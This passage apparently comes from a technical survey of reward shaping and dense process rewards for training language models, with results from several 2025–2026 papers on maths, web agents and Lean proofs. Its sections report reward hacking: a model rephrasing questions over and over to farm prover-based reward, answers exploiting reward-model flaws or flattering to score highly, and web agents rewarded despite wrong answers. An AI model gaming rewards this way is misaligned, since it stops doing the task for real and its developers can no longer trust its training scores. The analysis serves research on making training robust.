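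The formula can change which step training favours. Suppose α = 1, and one step leaves the model with a 0.5 chance of success and raises the prover's chance by 0.3, while another leaves the model with a 0.6 chance and doesn't affect the prover's. The first step gets 0.8 and the second 0.6. Favouring the first may be worthwhile if the model later learns to finish the solution as the prover would, but it isn't guaranteed to. The theory in *Rewarding Progress* requires instead that the steps' effects on the prover's chance of success not conflict too much with their effects on the model's.

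Setlur and colleagues also tried rewarding a strong prover's chance of success rather than the change in that chance. The model learned to rephrase the question over and over and never solved it. A strong prover can succeed from a rephrased question as easily as from the original, so every rephrasing earned a high score, much as an agent can pace back and forth to keep collecting a bonus given for moving in one direction.

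Later methods still computed the bonus as a difference but measured progress in other ways. *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2025) interrupts a long chain of reasoning after each block of thought and makes the model answer immediately. The bonus for a block is the change in the accuracy of these forced answers. On five sets of maths problems, average accuracy for one starting model was 55.9% with the bonus and 55.0% with outcome-only GRPO. For another, it was 47.1% with the bonus and 46.0% with outcome-only GRPO. These are also results on test problems. The gains are much smaller than those in *Rewarding Progress*, although the starting models had already been trained extensively.

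Some methods reward a language model for each search it makes. In *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026), a second model writes an answer after each search, and the search's reward is based on the change in that answer's score. *IG-Search* (2026) describes a method called IGPO, which bases the reward on the change in the log probability the model assigns to the correct answer. An increase from 0.1% to 1% therefore gives the same reward as an increase from 10% to 100%, so a search can receive a large reward while the correct answer remains very unlikely.

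*Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (2026) measures progress without extra sampling, by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to a step before and after reinforcement learning. It uses the result to choose among finished attempts, so a bad score can't distort training. Most other methods need many continuations from the same point. *Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) notes that this requirement makes them unusable for robots, which can't return to an earlier state at will.

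### The cost of the extra samples

Sampling continuations from partial text is possible but takes a lot of compute. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) cut each solution at five points and sampled four continuations from each point, or 20 per solution. Each segment's credit included the change in the estimated chance of success. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured its accuracy on 200 held-out maths problems.

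| Basis of comparison | Step rewards compared with outcome-only GRPO |
|---|---|
| Same number of updates | 1.5 points higher |
| Same training time | 7.8 points lower |
| Same number of generated tokens | 14.3 points lower |

The continuations used 91% of all generated tokens. With the same number of tokens, outcome-only GRPO made 584 updates and GRPO with step rewards made 50. Sampling one continuation per cut instead of four reduced the deficit to 6.8 points at equal tokens and 2.2 points at equal training time.

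The small lead after the same number of updates is roughly what the theory suggests. This potential is the model's own chance of success, so step rewards can make each update less noisy but can't improve its average direction. Using the same tokens to generate more solutions would also reduce noise.

Singh and colleagues found that weighting the step rewards too heavily was harmful even when they ignored cost. In a separate experiment with a higher learning rate and rescaled step scores, small weights made no clear difference, but a weight of 5 lowered accuracy by 12.4 points compared with outcome-only GRPO. The updates still pointed in almost the same direction as an independent estimate of the correct direction, so testing direction alone would not have revealed the problem.

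The results come from small models and fairly short answers, and they don't test a separate prover like the one Setlur and colleagues used. Scoring that takes less compute may also change the trade-off between the benefits of dense rewards and the compute they require. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) uses a language model's judgement of the reasoning as a dense reward, and a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters learned maths about 1.1 times as efficiently, measured by success rate over training steps. That figure again leaves out the judge's compute. *Stop Summation* (2025) had already observed that dense rewards work well in games and robotics, but that it is hard to improve advanced reasoning in language models with them.

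### Subgoals for web agents

Web tasks resemble the corridor more closely than maths problems do, because an agent may need many clicks and often gets stuck partway. *A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, March 2026) used subgoals to build a potential for such tasks. A large model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, writes the subgoals. To open the first item on a GitLab to-do list, for example, the agent should log in, go to the list, review it and open the first item.

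These subgoal lists were a useful but imperfect guide to task success. Of the attempts that completed every subgoal, 79% succeeded, but about 40% of successful attempts had missed at least one subgoal.

From successful attempts, Wang and colleagues computed a progress label for every step. It rises in a straight line from one subgoal to the next and reaches 1 on the last step. A network learns to predict these labels, and its prediction P(s) provides the shaping reward

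α[P(s′) − P(s)]

This differs from the exact form in three ways. First, it leaves out γ, although the returns include a discount factor. Second, the network keeps learning during training, so the potential changes. Third, the potential approaches 1 at the end of a successful attempt instead of dropping to 0. An agent that completes three of four subgoals and then gives a wrong answer can therefore keep roughly 0.75α in shaping reward.

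Wang and colleagues say that they follow a looser approach than exact shaping. Their subgoals can bias the agent, although they argue otherwise because a separate critic learns only from success at the task. The policy still learns from advantages that include the shaping reward. If the critic learned from the shaped reward too, exact shaping would eventually cancel out of those advantages. Because it doesn't, the shaping never cancels, and a wrong potential can keep influencing the policy throughout training.

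The test, WebArena-Lite, has 165 tasks on websites modeled on real kinds of sites, and the score is the share of tasks an agent completes. The table shows the results for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model.

| Training | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation of demonstrations | 30.9% |
| Imitation, then DigiRL | 33.3% |
| Imitation, then WebRL | 35.1% |
| Imitation, then training with subgoals | 43.0% |

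DigiRL and WebRL are earlier reinforcement learning methods for agents that use software. Wang and colleagues' method completed 13 more tasks than WebRL. When they removed the potential but kept the rest of the method, the success rate levelled off at about 35%, which is good evidence that the progress reward caused most of the gain. However, they also checked their agent often on this benchmark during training, so it is a weaker test than a set of tasks held back until the end.

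Agents also got stuck midway less often, in about 21% of attempts compared with 33% after imitation alone, but the share that stopped with the wrong result rose to about 31%. Wang and colleagues saw this rise in all the trained agents and attribute it to the large reward for finishing. The model that judged success during training made this problem worse, because it often checked only whether the agent had reached the right page, not whether its answer was correct.

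### Proof steps checked by Lean

A theorem prover can score steps without a learned judge. Lean is a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, and it reports which tactics, the commands in a proof, contain errors. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, June 2026) turned these reports into process rewards.

Every tactic in a valid proof scores 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the tactic with the error and all later ones score −0.1. The program subtracts the share of valid proofs in the group from each score and adds the result to the ordinary GRPO credit for the tactic's first token only. This token usually names the tactic, so it largely determines what the step does.

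If one of four proofs is valid, each tactic in it receives extra credit of 0.75, while a sound tactic in a failed proof receives −0.30 and a faulty one −0.35. Most of the signal therefore repeats information about whether the whole proof succeeded, and sound and faulty tactics in failed proofs differ by only 0.05. The tactic scores may matter more when all four proofs fail, because outcome-only GRPO then provides no learning signal, while the scores still discourage faulty tactics twice as strongly as sound ones.

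Kim and Yun relate their scores to potential-based shaping by working backwards from the end of each proof. They set the final potential to zero and choose the earlier potentials so that the differences match the scores. This is possible for any list of rewards, so it can't show that the rewards are safe. A real potential has only one value for the starting theorem, but this method gives it −3 for a valid proof with three tactics, −10 for a valid proof with ten, and +0.2 for a failed proof with two sound tactics and one faulty one. Kim and Yun state that they don't claim a formal guarantee.

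Two models were trained on 10,000 examples and tested on MiniF2F and ProofNet, two standard sets of theorems. The table shows the percentage of theorems for which at least one attempt passed Lean's check.

| Starting model | Test | Attempts | Before this training | Outcome only | Outcome and tactic scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| STP-Lean | MiniF2F | 32 | 55.9 | 55.7 | 57.1 |
| STP-Lean | MiniF2F | 64 | 56.7 | 57.9 | 59.2 |
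| STP-Lean | ProofNet | 32 | 17.2 | 17.4 | 18.6 |
| STP-Lean | ProofNet | 64 | 19.1 | 19.0 | 19.0 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | MiniF2F | 32 | 54.9 | 55.3 | 56.3 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | MiniF2F | 64 | 57.2 | 57.4 | 57.8 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | ProofNet | 32 | 16.8 | 16.8 | 17.6 |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 | ProofNet | 64 | 17.7 | 17.6 | 18.5 |

The tactic scores added between 0 and 1.4 points to outcome-only training. The standard deviations are as large as 1 point, so any single difference could be chance, though none of the eight differences is negative. The scores require almost no extra computation, because Lean has to check the proofs anyway. Kim and Yun also tried crediting each tactic with the sum of the scores from that tactic onward, as a return would. On MiniF2F, this did no better than outcome-only training.

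A sound step isn't necessarily progress. In one failed proof about an unknown function f, the model wrote out the assumption for nine pairs of numbers and then called a tactic that can't reason about unknown functions. Lean found an error only in that call, so the useless steps before it got the milder penalty. A potential that estimated the chance of finishing the proof would have given those steps little or no credit.

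### Squashing a reward model's score

In work on language models, "reward shaping" can also mean something that has nothing to do with potentials. Many developers train a reward model on human comparisons of answers and use its score as the task reward. The score often has no upper limit, and training can find answers that score very highly without being good. Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, squash the score into the range from 0 to 1:

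1/(1 + exp(−(r − r_ref)))

where r is the answer's score and r_ref is the score of a reference answer to the same prompt.

This limits how much a model can gain from extreme scores. An answer that scores 4 above the reference gets a reward of 0.982, and one that exploits a flaw in the reward model to score 10 above it gets 0.99995, so exploiting the flaw adds 0.018 to the reward instead of 6.

Squashing doesn't correct the reward model's mistakes. If the model scores a flattering answer above an accurate one, the flattering answer also gets the higher squashed score. Squashing can also change how policies rank by average score. A policy that always beats the reference by 1 has a squashed average of 0.73. A policy that beats it by 4 half the time and loses by 1 otherwise has a higher raw average, 1.5, but a lower squashed average, 0.63.

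GRPO can also undo much of the protection. Suppose three answers beat the reference by 4 and a fourth exploits the flaw to beat it by 10. The squashed scores are almost equal, but GRPO divides by their tiny standard deviation, so the fourth answer gets a credit of about 1.7, the same as without squashing. Without that division, the fourth answer's credit is only 0.013.
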